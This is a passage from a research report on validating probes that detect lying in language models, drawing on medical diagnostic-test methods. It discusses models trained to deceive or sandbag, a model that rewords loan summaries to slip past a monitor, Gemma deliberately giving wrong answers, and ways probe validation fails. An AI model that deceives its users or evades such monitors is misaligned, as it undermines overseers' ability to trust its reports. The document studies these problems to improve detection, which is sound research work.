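Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of tokens hardly mattered, but none of their five options used the last token of the response alone, which may explain why their results seem to conflict with these. Averaging is not always better, though. Bajwa and Poesio's last-token probes were among the best at detecting sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief. The sycophantic and candid replies in their data differed mainly in the final word, and averaging diluted that difference.

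### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often refit a probe for each model or prompt they study. Experiments in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) suggest that refitting can itself produce large differences in the results. In a simple game, the prompt gives Llama-3.1-8B a secret value, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and ran 1,000 trials with each.

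Jayabahu trained one probe on ally trials under a reference instruction, then froze it and applied it to the other 14 versions of the instruction. Jayabahu also fitted a new probe to the ally trials of each version. On one version, the frozen and refitted probes both classified held-out ally trials perfectly. On the same rival trials, however, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080, which means the refitted probe's ranking was almost completely reversed. The validation data could not reveal this because the model is always supposed to tell an ally the truth, so a probe that tracks the expected answer does as well on ally trials as one that tracks the truth.

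Across the 14 versions, the refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000, while the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Two versions led the model to deceive rivals at almost the same rate, 80.3% and 80.5%, but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. A researcher who saw only the refitted results might conclude that some instructions made the model hide the truth.

Refitting a probe sometimes works better than freezing it. In a harder version of the game, the model had to compare two quantities to work out the secret value. Probes fitted on the easier game and then frozen scored as low as 0.282 on a Gemma model, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both. These results all come from a game with one-token answers, and Jayabahu did not test whether a probe frozen from another reference instruction would have been equally stable.

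A refitted probe is like a new batch of reagents in a medical laboratory. Evidence about one set of weights does not automatically apply to another set made by the same recipe. Abdel Ghafar and El-Masry advise using a single batch of reagents when estimating precision, since switching batches can add variation. Developers can measure that variation by testing several batches, as the researchers did for the tuberculosis test. A probe's developer should likewise report how much repeated fits differ.

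### Typing errors, rewording and chat format

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran something close to a laboratory interference study on truth probes. They added increasing amounts of typing errors and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged clauses into the word order used by Yoda in *Star Wars*, and machine-translated statements into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each altered text was for the model by its perplexity, which rises as the model gives the words a lower probability.

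On simple factual statements, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96. Performance fell as the text became more unusual, with similar declines across four datasets and most of the ten models. The decline was about as steep on questions the model could answer correctly, so a lack of knowledge does not explain it. Translation reduced the AUROC sharply even though it did not measurably raise perplexity.

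The researchers trained new probes on each altered dataset to test whether true and false statements remained separable in the activations, so their results do not show how a frozen monitor would perform. It would probably do worse, because it could not adapt to the altered text. For example, Haller's team found that retrained non-linear probes did no worse on negated statements, whereas Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that probes trained on the original statements failed on negated ones.

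Haller's team acknowledges that some of these alterations are unrealistic, since users rarely scatter punctuation through their messages. The team did not test paraphrases because they are hard to generate automatically without changing the meaning.

Cooney's team did reword the monitor's own question, which is whether the model has just lied. They trained two more probes, using the questions of whether the model was being honest and whether its answer was truthful. The median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for the original question and 0.79 for each alternative. The differences on individual models were larger and inconsistent. Asking about honesty instead of lying lowered balanced accuracy for DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.87 to 0.73, while asking about truthfulness raised it for Qwen 3.5 4B from 0.82 to 0.88. A developer who changes the question therefore has to test the new probe on the model it will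 monitor.

Chat formatting can alter what a probe reads without changing a word of the conversation. Software marks the start of each turn with special tokens, and Llama models use several while Gemma models use fewer. Jayabahu points out that this makes the third token from the end a different kind of token in each family. Formats also differ in how much of the conversation they keep. *Telling FIBS* asks a follow-up question after the model answers. Nemotron-3's default format then deletes the model's earlier reasoning, while Kimi K3's keeps it. The paper tests both models with and without the reasoning, a check that any developer of a follow-up probe could copy.

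### How many honest responses a false positive rate requires

Suppose a monitor raises no alarms on *n* independent honest responses. If its true false positive rate is *p*, the probability of this clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

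*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under what drug safety analysts call the rule of 3, if a side effect never occurs among *n* patients in a trial, its risk could still be as high as 3/*n* (*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*). A probe's developer therefore needs about 3,000 honest responses without an alarm to support a false positive rate of 0.1%. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026), which is about inspecting manufactured goods, gives the exact formula, *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up, where *p* is the false positive rate.

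| False positive rate to support | Honest responses needed, with no alarms |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Supporting a claim that the false-alarm rate is at most 0.1% takes about 4,700 honest responses if the monitor raises one false alarm, and about 6,300 if it raises two. The four Goldowsky-Dill test sets contain between 38 and 375 honest responses each. Zero false alarms would rule out only rates above 7.6% on the smallest set and above 0.8% on the largest.

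The rule assumes that the responses are independent. Three thousand answers to thirty prompts provide much less evidence than answers to three thousand prompts. For one set of web tasks, Gao therefore counted task templates instead of records. The set had only 23 harmless templates for setting a threshold, too few to support even a 10% rate.

Choosing the threshold from a sample adds uncertainty about the false positive rate. *FARE* (2026), a paper on detecting when a service has secretly swapped its image generator, calculates this uncertainty for a threshold set on 10,000 genuine images to give a false positive rate of 0.1%. The 95% range for the true rate is 0.048% to 0.171%. By the same formula, if a developer uses the highest of 100 honest scores as the threshold for a 1% false positive rate, the range is 0.03% to 3.6%.

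None of these calculations protects against a calibration sample that differs from the responses the monitor will score. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, Gao set a threshold with a 95% upper bound of 8.9% on the false positive rate. On new harmless cases, the monitor flagged 14 of 75, or 18.7%. If the two sets had come from the same distribution, this many false alarms would have occurred only about 0.2% of the time.

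### What an analytical validation report should contain

*Validation of biomarkers to predict response to immunotherapy in cancer* lists what a laboratory must establish about a biomarker test. The list includes accuracy, precision, the range of results it can report, quality control, and consistent performance across laboratories if more than one will run the test. FDA guidance from January 2025 also emphasizes how laboratories collect, handle and store samples, according to R&D World. For a probe, sample handling corresponds to everything that happens to a conversation before the probe reads it. A report on a probe could cover the same ground with these items:

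- The exact model version and number format, the chat format, the layer, the token rule, the weights and the threshold, together with the code that computes the score.
- A set of stored responses with their expected scores and an allowed margin of error. This is the closest substitute for a reference material, and another team could use it to check its own implementation.
- The variation in both the AUROC and the true positive rate at the chosen threshold when the developer changes the seed, batch size, number format, layer or token rule.
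- Results for one frozen probe across all conditions, beside results for probes refitted to each.
- The share of honest responses that newly trigger an alarm, and the share of lies that no longer do, after typing errors, paraphrase, translation and changes of chat format.
- The false positive rate on honest responses that played no part in setting the threshold, with the number of independent responses, their source, the number of alarms and the 95% upper bound. The report should state whether the rate applies to each token, response or whole task.
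- The changes to the model or its software that require a new test.

An operator who adopts the probe would not have to repeat all of this. In medicine, the manufacturer validates a test, and each laboratory then verifies that the test performs as claimed before using it on patients. An operator could similarly verify the probe by rerunning the stored responses and measuring the false positive rate on a fresh sample of its own honest traffic.

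## Clinical validity and its reference standard: how to establish that a model lied

A probe can return the same score on every computer and still measure the wrong thing, so clinical validation requires an independent way to tell which responses are lies. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) calls this benchmark the reference standard. A reference standard without error is a gold standard.

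Checking whether a response is false is usually easy, but establishing what the model believed when it gave the response is much harder. Two models can give the same false answer when only one is lying.

### The definition on four difficult cases

*Telling FIBS* gives a formal version of the usual definition of a lie, a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A response contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement *s* for which

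Bel(not-*s* | *C*)

holds, meaning that the model believes *s* to be false in context *C*. The context is everything that comes before the response, including the model's own reasoning.

The word "believes" need not imply anything about consciousness. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system will do. Programmers already attribute beliefs this way when they decide that a model "thinks" their project uses a different tool and correct it in the next prompt.

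The definition gives clear answers in some cases and not in others.

| Case | Example | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion | A model names the wrong capital because it never learned the right one | No |
| Reflex | Fine-tuning has taught a model to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice | Unclear, because the name may trigger the answer without any belief about it |
| Role-play | A model playing a secret service agent assures the president that a facility is secure, although its instructions imply a breach | Unclear, because the model may regard the exchange as fiction |
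| Sincere error | Training on documents about a fictional world has convinced a model of a false fact, which it repeats | No |

In the Alice case, the model would give Bob the right answer, so in some sense it knows that answer. But training may have taught it that the right answer is different when Alice asks. Cooney and colleagues would not count a purely reflexive response as a lie, because they require the model to know that it is lying in that context. Some earlier researchers count a response as a lie if the model holds the contrary belief in any context, so they would count the Alice case.

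A researcher can also mislabel sincere errors as lies by training a model to assert something false and assuming that it still represents the truth internally.

### Why Smith, Chughtai and Nanda doubt the existing test sets

Smith and his coauthors work at Google DeepMind, and Chughtai also helped develop the Goldowsky-Dill probe. They argue that researchers do not yet have the examples they would need to validate a deception detector. The argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

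1. To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest.
2. The deceptive examples must include strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something.
3. Whether an example is strategic depends on the model's beliefs and goals.
4. In existing test sets, researchers cannot establish those beliefs and goals with confidence.
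5. Therefore, researchers lack the examples they need.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute if the aim is to measure accuracy, but Smith and colleagues suggest a different kind of test that doesn't require anyone to label statements as lies. Two equally skilled players compete in a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets a lie detector. If that player wins more than half the time, the detector is useful. However, a detector could pass this test without detecting lies. In the game Werewolf, for example, the werewolves have the most reason to lie, so a detector that merely recognized werewolves would do well.

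Premise 2 draws on research into animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play, because whining has worked before. A poker player, by contrast, bluffs based on a prediction of what the opponent will believe. The paper gives two reasons for insisting on examples like the bluff. A strategic deceiver could undermine the tests that developers use to find other bad behavior, and a detector that works on reflexes may respond to something absent in strategic deception. This premise matters more for the strong hope than for the weak one, because a detector that also flags reflexes can still be useful under the weak hope.

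Premise 3 follows from the definition of strategic deception, but it is hard to apply. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favoring loan applicants of certain nationalities and penalized it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith's team expects that it was a habit but says that only further investigation could settle the question. An experimenter could test the dog by checking whether it stops whining when its owner is obviously skeptical. Researchers can similarly vary a model's prompt and check whether its answers depend on what the listener seems to believe.

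The evidence for premise 4 comes largely from the team's own experiments with role-play and identity. The secret service scenario comes from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they know or have been given. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the president with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as though it were writing a story. When the researchers asked it who had most likely written such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer. It rarely gave those answers for prompts from real applications.

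In another experiment, the system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini gave up this identity only after extensive interrogation with strong evidence, or in response to jailbreak-like prompts. When the prompt instead said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini returned to its own identity as soon as the user said it could stop role-playing. Gemini's claim to be Qwen may therefore be sincere under the first prompt and role-play under the second.

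A third example tests whether a model will lie to prevent harm. The prompt asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, demands a single letter, and adds that a correct answer will help the user build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often chose a wrong letter and then said it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Someone who saw only the letter would label it a lie, but a model that intended to deceive would not normally reveal that its answer was wrong. Gemma may have been trying to obey the demand for a letter while still refusing to help. Or it may have been trying to deceive the user but failed to suppress its usual disclaimer.

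These cases reflect a general difficulty in inferring what a language model believes. An observer who knows what an animal wants and what it does can often infer what it believes. Nobody knows with much confidence what a language model wants, and in a conversation its only actions are its words. Levinstein and Herrmann similarly argue in *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* that people reveal their beliefs through actions, such as investing in a stock index, whereas a chatbot can only produce more text.

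Premise 4 is strongest for staged conversations and weaker for agents, which can act in ways that contradict what they report. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also provides some evidence that belief is a useful concept for recent models. It finds that highly capable models are coherent enough for attributed beliefs to predict their behavior well, although this was not necessarily true of early models. But even if a model is generally coherent, its belief at the moment of a suspected lie can remain uncertain, because that is when its own words are least reliable.

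Smith's team accepts that a detector trained on simple cases might already recognize strategic deception. But the team concludes that, without good examples of such deception, nobody could demonstrate this well enough to justify a costly decision such as pausing a deployment.

Many researchers have responded by trying to detect statements that the model knows are false, as in the definition of lying above, instead of deceptive intent. This makes examples easier to collect, and researchers don't have to show that the model was trying to mislead anyone. They still have to decide whether a role-playing model believes its lines and whether a prompt has changed what the model believes.

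### Does a model believe its character's lines?

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B fifteen personas: ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical characters from past eras. For each persona, the study collected false statements that the persona would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves.

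The researchers then looked for signs of belief in three ways. A truth probe scored each statement on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. In a challenge test, they inserted the claim as the model's own answer, asked the model whether it was sure, and pointed out that many experts disagree. In a generalization test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

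The table compares two ways of training a persona with emergent misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B. In emergent misalignment, narrow training on harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly across many subjects.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A longer character-training procedure | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
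| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different statements, including denials of historical atrocities, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

A system prompt alone made Llama identify itself as the persona every time but had little effect on how it represented the truth. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that ordinary role-play is shallow, while deeper training can begin to change what a model treats as true. If so, a model prompted to play Darwin still represents the aether as false when it defends it. A definition of lying that ignores intent would count this defense as a lie, even though an actor who said the same thing on stage would not be deceiving anyone.

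These results are weak grounds for labeling individual responses. Statements with higher probe scores were more likely to survive a challenge, but the average correlation within a persona was only 0.21. The probe may also track how plausible or coherent a statement sounds. And researchers who label lies with a truth probe can't use those labels to validate a similar probe. Von Klinski and colleagues add that Sturgeon's team placed the probed statements in the user's turn, which leaves open whether the model would have made them itself.

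Longer conversations can produce much larger changes. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, then replayed a dialogue about AI consciousness to the model. By the end of the dialogue, the probe's ranking of these answers had reversed on questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences, while basic science questions were largely unaffected. A science fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. The dialogue may have changed Gemma's beliefs, or the probe may respond to whatever answer suits the conversation. Distinguishing these explanations would require a measure of belief independent of the probe.

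### The persona's belief or the default assistant's

Von Klinski's team defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the belief of the model's default persona, the helpful assistant, so it doesn't have to find out what a role-playing model believes. To find the assistant's belief, the team asks each question five times under an ordinary assistant prompt, with random sampling turned on, and looks for a consistent answer. It discards questions that the assistant gets wrong.

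The choice of definition can reverse a label. Suppose a model is playing an astronomer who follows Ptolemy.

| The model's statement | Label by the persona's belief | Label by the default assistant's belief |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun goes around the Earth | Honest | Lie |
| The Earth goes around the Sun | Lie | Honest |

The argument for using the default belief is that a falsehood can harm users whatever role the model was playing. A chatbot that drifts into the character of a conspiracy theorist gives people the same misinformation as one that lies deliberately. The default belief is also much easier to measure.

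However, this definition counts a novelist's villain as a liar, and also Gemini when a prompt has apparently convinced it that it is Qwen. A monitor built on this definition could raise many false alarms on a service where people write fiction. Labels based on the persona's belief would avoid these alarms but would also excuse a model that had sincerely adopted a harmful character.

The better definition depends on the context of use. A monitor for protecting users from misinformation can reasonably use the default belief. A safety argument about whether a model is knowingly hiding a goal has to be based on what the model believes in the conversation where it denies the goal. A validation report should state which definition it used, because a probe could do well under one and badly under the other.

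### Three kinds of evidence for belief

Cooney's team sorts evidence that a model holds a belief into three kinds and does not claim that any one is sufficient alone.

Behavioral evidence of what a model believes comes from what it writes or does. The model may state the belief in its reasoning, give the true answer when it isn't under pressure to lie, or complete a task in a way that makes sense only if it holds the belief. However, the test itself may change the belief. Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" probably doesn't change it, but supplying part of the answer might.

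Internal evidence comes from activations. For example, some researchers train one model to describe what another's activations represent. Cooney's team considers such methods promising in principle but not yet reliable enough.

Instillation evidence comes from how the model acquired the belief, whether from a prompt or in training. Researchers usually assume a model knows that Paris is the capital of France, because its training data repeats the fact so often. The assumption is less safe for an implausible claim added through fine-tuning.

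*Telling FIBS* uses a similar scheme to write rules for labeling. It accepts any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something:

- The context contains clear evidence for it, such as a result from a software tool.
- The model asserts it once the researcher removes the pressure to lie and changes as little else as possible.
- The model performs well on training data that it could not have learned without accepting the fact.

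The paper calls a falsehood contextual if it meets the first condition, because a careful reader can identify it from the transcript. It calls the others introspective. The labels are most certain for contextual falsehoods, but a monitor that reads the text could catch those too. A probe has more to add on introspective falsehoods, where the labels are less certain. The third condition is especially hard to satisfy, since a model can often do well on the training data by learning a reflex.

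### Checking that a trained belief is real

A model organism is a model that researchers train to show an unwanted behavior. Cooney's team examined seven families of model organisms used in earlier work and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One set had been trained to underperform on tests, and its developers wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

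Asking a model about its goals and behavior does not establish whether it lied. The ordinary version of Llama-3.3-70B, which has no hidden goal, confessed to one or to related behavior on 4 of 22 yes-or-no questions. On another set of questions, it admitted to behaviors it had never been trained to show. It did so 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. Researchers have built many model organisms on this Llama model, so some of these organisms may be unable to report their own objectives even when they answer honestly.

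Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new organisms on Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer. One believes the user is female. If the user asks about their gender, it reasons that it knows this and should deny it, then says it has no information about their gender. The researchers kept only responses in which the reasoning showed the belief.

Because the training data included examples of such reasoning, the model could have learned to reproduce the words without holding the belief. The team tested this with unfamiliar tasks. In one, the user asks for a French translation of "Yesterday I went to the bakery", and the spelling of the French verb depends on the speaker's gender. Across such tasks, the organisms built on Qwen 3.6 27B assumed the intended gender 78% of the time, and those built on Qwen 3.5 27B did so 60% of the time. An organism from earlier work, also trained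 to believe the user was female, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

The new results are good evidence that the belief extends beyond the training examples. A model can often complete the task without using the belief, so a figure below 100% does not show that the belief is absent. But the figures are averages over many tasks, so they do not prove that the model was using the belief in any particular denial.

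### Why verified lies may be the easier ones

Showing that a model believed the opposite of what it said already requires detecting a lie. Cooney's team calls this a form of circularity, because a researcher can include a lie in the test set only if some method has identified it, so the test set leaves out lies that no available method can detect.

Suppose a model tells 100 lies and researchers can verify 60 of them. A probe catches 54 of those 60, so its developers report a true positive rate of 90%. If the probe catches only 16 of the other 40, its real rate across all 100 lies is 70%, but the developers can't see this from a test set that contains only the verified lies.

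Doctors have the same problem when only some patients undergo the definitive test, perhaps because it is expensive or invasive. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues call the resulting error "verification bias". Statisticians can often correct for it if they know why some patients went unverified. Correcting for it is harder with lies, which may go unverified precisely because they are hard to detect.

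The bias may differ between detectors, and it is most obvious when a detector relies on the same evidence as the verification. Cooney's team acknowledges that its model organisms favored a monitor that read their reasoning, because the team had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the belief. A probe that reads only the final answer is more independent of the verification, but not fully, because the activations on the answer depend partly on the reasoning before it. It is an open question whether lies that one method can verify are generally easier for other methods to detect.

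### What happens when researchers check the labels

Cooney's team audited a dataset in which Llama-3.3-70B answers multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. The dataset labels a wrong answer as a lie if the prompt made the question sound dangerous and the model answered the same question correctly under several harmless wordings.

A model trained not to refuse requests first checked the source questions. It judged that 20% had the wrong answer marked as correct, 8% had several correct or ambiguous answers, and 2% had no correct answer. The researchers' spot checks found a similarly high error rate. The checking model then reviewed Llama's responses and disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels.

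The checker judged whether the official answer was correct, not what Llama believed, so these figures do not directly measure how many lie labels were wrong. If Llama consistently gave the official answer to harmless questions and changed it under pressure, it may have been lying even if the official answer was wrong. But a model is likely to be unsure about a flawed question and to change its answer by chance, which could explain why the disagreement was so much higher among supposed lies. The problem also varied between versions of the dataset. In one that another team had made with Claude Sonnet 3.7, the checker marked 15 questions as potentially ambiguous but flagged only one label as clearly wrong, and Cooney's team disagreed with that judgment.

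In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families. They asked each model a question neutrally and then under pressure, and treated a contradiction as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with access to the correct answers and other background information, and about 25% of the labels changed.

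The labels were least stable for what the team calls self-sycophancy, where a model judges a message differently if the prompt presents it as the model's own. Under review, 46% of these labels were unstable. The team found that on sycophancy tests, a hint about the user's opinion sometimes changed the answer at random, either toward the user's view or away from it. The original method had counted every random change toward the user's view as sycophancy.

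The review did not produce a gold standard either. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten sycophancy examples, but on only eight of ten factual lies and six of ten statements made in games. With ten examples, 80% observed agreement is compatible with a true rate from about 44% to 97%. GPT-5's instructions also defined lying more broadly, to include omissions and true but misleading statements, so some labels may have changed because of the new definition.

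Similar disagreements arise in MASK, which labels a response by comparing it with one chosen fact. In one case, a model working for a church admitted that the staff knew about rodents in the building, so the response was labelled honest. But the model also invented reassuring details, such as a claim that the rodents kept well away from the sanctuary. Smith and colleagues found that an automated judge who read the whole transcript often identified lies in responses that MASK had not labelled as lies.

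### How label errors limit a perfect detector

Suppose, as an upper-bound illustration, that the checker was always right in the first audit, so every disagreement means a wrong label. Then 34% of the responses labeled as lies are honest, and 13% of those labeled as honest are lies. A perfect detector flags every real lie and nothing else.

It flags only 66% of the responses labeled as lies, so its true positive rate appears to be 66%. It also flags the 13% of supposedly honest responses that are really lies, which look like false alarms. If *a* is the share of lie labels that are wrong and *b* the share of honest labels that are wrong, the measured balanced accuracy is

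1 − (*a* + *b*)/2 = 1 − (0.34 + 0.13)/2 = 0.765

The AUROC would also be 0.765 if the labeling errors were unrelated to how the detector ranks the real lies among themselves and the honest responses among themselves.

An imperfect detector also moves toward chance, as long as its mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the labels:

measured accuracy − 0.5 = (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true accuracy − 0.5)

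Here the first factor is 0.53. A detector that measured 0.70 on this dataset would really have a balanced accuracy of about 0.88.

Label errors can also make a detector look better than it is. A probe that has learned the same mistakes as the labels, perhaps because both treat any change of answer under pressure as a lie, would appear to be 100% accurate. If the dataset contained equal numbers of responses with each label, the probe would actually catch 84% of lies and falsely flag 28% of honest responses. A low score on a poorly labeled dataset may therefore understate a probe's accuracy, and a very high score is a reason to suspect that the probe has learned the labeling errors.

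Confirming a low false positive rate requires especially accurate labels. If 13% of the supposedly honest responses are lies, a perfect detector will appear to have a false positive rate of 13%, and no one could use the dataset to show that it meets a limit of 1%. *Telling FIBS* estimates a label error rate of 0.74% in its 163,016 training examples. Even a test set with that error rate could not confirm a false positive rate of 0.1%. The estimate comes from comparing the labels with the judgments of Claude Fable 5, so it would also miss any mistakes the labels and Claude share.

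Errors of this size are serious in medicine too. *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* (McHugh, Snyder and Yager, 2019) found, in simulations of typical diagnostic studies, that wrongly classifying as few as 5% of patients can invalidate estimates of a test's accuracy.

### Medical methods for an imperfect reference standard

Medicine has long had to evaluate tests without a gold standard. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues, 2013) states that most conditions have no single error-free test. Umemneku Chikere's team reviewed 209 articles on the methods researchers use when they lack a gold standard. Some of these methods suit lie detection better than others.

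| Method | How it works | Use for lies |
|---|---|---|
| Composite reference standard | Combine several imperfect tests by a rule fixed in advance, leaving out the test under study | Good, if the tests rely on different evidence |
| Expert panel | Specialists weigh all the evidence on each case | Good for long agent transcripts, if the panel does not see the probe's score |
| Correction | Adjust the results for the known error rates of the reference standard | Limited, because the error rates of belief labels are unknown |
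| Latent class analysis | Estimate the accuracy of every test from the pattern of agreement among them | Risky, because detectors may share mistakes |
| Discrepancy analysis | Recheck only the cases where the new test and the reference standard disagree | Poor, because it favors the new test |

A composite standard for lies might require that a model give the true answer to several neutral questions, return to this answer when the incentive to lie disappears, and act on the same belief in another task. Researchers would have to set the rule before they saw any probe scores. Requiring all three would leave few honest responses among those labeled as lies, but would also exclude more of the lies that are hard to verify.

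*Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* says a panel is appropriate when a condition is vaguely defined or has no accepted reference standard. Both are true of lying by language models. The review also warns that forceful members can dominate a panel, and that members who know the new test's result may let it influence their diagnosis. A panel of language models needs particular care because models with similar training may agree for the same bad reason.

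Shared mistakes are also the main problem with latent class analysis. The simplest versions assume that the tests' errors are independent given the true condition. Two probes that read the same activations are unlikely to meet this assumption. If both respond to role-play, the analysis could treat their agreement as evidence that they detect lies. More complex versions allow for dependence, but Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that different versions can fit the same data well and still give different estimates of accuracy.

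In discrepancy analysis, a developer rereads only the responses where the probe contradicts the label and corrects the labels that turn out to be wrong. This saves work, but each correction raises the probe's measured accuracy, while mistakes that the probe shares with the labels go unnoticed. Rereading a random sample of the cases where the probe and label agree would reveal some of these mistakes.

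When the error rates are unknown, researchers can still calculate the best and worst possible results. Goldowsky-Dill's role-play set, for example, has 172 deceptive and 140 ambiguous responses. Suppose a probe catches 163 of the 172 clear lies, or 95%, and all the ambiguous responses are lies too. Its true positive rate would be 52% if it missed all 140 ambiguous responses and 97% if it caught them all. The true rate is probably between these extremes, but results on the clear cases alone cannot narrow the range.

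## How the categories in a dataset can inflate a probe's accuracy

Even with correct labels, a probe can score well without detecting lies. Test sets usually combine responses from several categories, such as topics, tasks, prompt templates or source datasets, and lies are more common in some categories than in others. A probe can then predict the label by recognizing the category, which is a confounder because it varies with the label.

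For example, a test set might combine sales chats, in which the model often lies, with arithmetic questions, in which it rarely does. A probe that only distinguished sales chats from arithmetic questions would rank most lies above most honest answers, but it could not distinguish lies from honest claims within the sales chats.

### Pooled AUROC as an average over pairs of categories

The AUROC compares every lie with every honest response, so it can be broken down by the categories the two responses come from. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of all lies that belong to category *i*, and *q*ⱼ the share of all honest responses that belong to category *j*. Let *A*ᵢⱼ be the chance that a random lie from *i* scores above a random honest response from *j*, with a tie counting as half. A randomly chosen lie and honest response come from *i* and *j* with probability *p*ᵢ*q*ⱼ, so

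AUROC = Σ *p*ᵢ *q*ⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of categories. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on biased labels in medical data, gives the formula for two groups. The terms where *i* and *j* are the same measure how well the probe ranks responses within a category. The other terms compare lies in one category with honest responses in another.

Suppose category A has 90 lies and 10 honest replies, and category B has 10 lies and 90 honest replies. A probe gives every reply in A the same high score and every reply in B the same low score.

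| Lie from | Honest reply from | Share of pairs | Chance that the lie scores higher | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
| A | B | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| B | A | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| B | B | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.045 |

The contributions add up to an AUROC of 0.90, although the probe does no better than chance within either category. Only 18% of the pairs compare replies from the same category, so perfect ranking within each category would raise the pooled AUROC only to 0.99. The pooled figure therefore obscures most of the difference between a useless probe and an excellent one.

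For a score that only says whether a response belongs to one particular category, the formula simplifies to

AUROC = ½ + (*p* − *q*)/2

where *p* is that category's share of the lies and *q* its share of the honest responses. In the example, this is ½ + (0.9 − 0.1)/2 = 0.90.

The four Goldowsky-Dill test sets also differ in their share of deceptive responses. In the role-play set, 74% of the unambiguous responses are deceptive, compared with 24% in the set where a trader decides whether to report an illegal trade. If the four sets were pooled, a score based only on which set a response came from could reach an AUROC of 0.69. Goldowsky-Dill's team avoided this problem by reporting each set separately, but a single set can also contain categories. In the sandbagging set, for example, a probe could do well by detecting the tasks on which the model underperforms.

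### When pooling hides a good probe

Pooling can also make a probe look worse than it is. Suppose that two categories, C and D, each contain equal numbers of lies and honest replies, and that within each one a probe scores every lie above every honest reply. However, everything in C scores higher than everything in D, perhaps because C is fiction. Each of the four kinds of pair makes up a quarter of the total. The probe gets both within-category kinds right, as well as lies from C against honest replies from D. It gets lies from D against honest replies from C wrong. The pooled AUROC is therefore

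¼ × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) = 0.75

*Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) makes the general point that inconsistent rankings between groups can lower the overall AUC even when a classifier does well within each group.

This offset would fully affect an operator who uses one threshold for all replies. A low threshold catches every lie but also flags every honest reply in C. A high threshold flags no honest replies but misses every lie in D. Separate thresholds for C and D would catch every lie without false alarms, if the operator can tell which category each reply belongs to. An auditor who reads only fiction transcripts would not need to adjust for the offset.

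### Chest X-ray classifiers that recognized the hospital

Radiology has an example of this inflation. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained image classifiers on chest X-rays from two US hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the NIH Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. A model that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital had an AUROC of 0.861. The simplified formula gives nearly the same result, since Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the others.

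The researchers then tested the classifier they had trained on both hospitals:

| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Both hospitals pooled | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana University's network, which supplied no training images | 0.815 |

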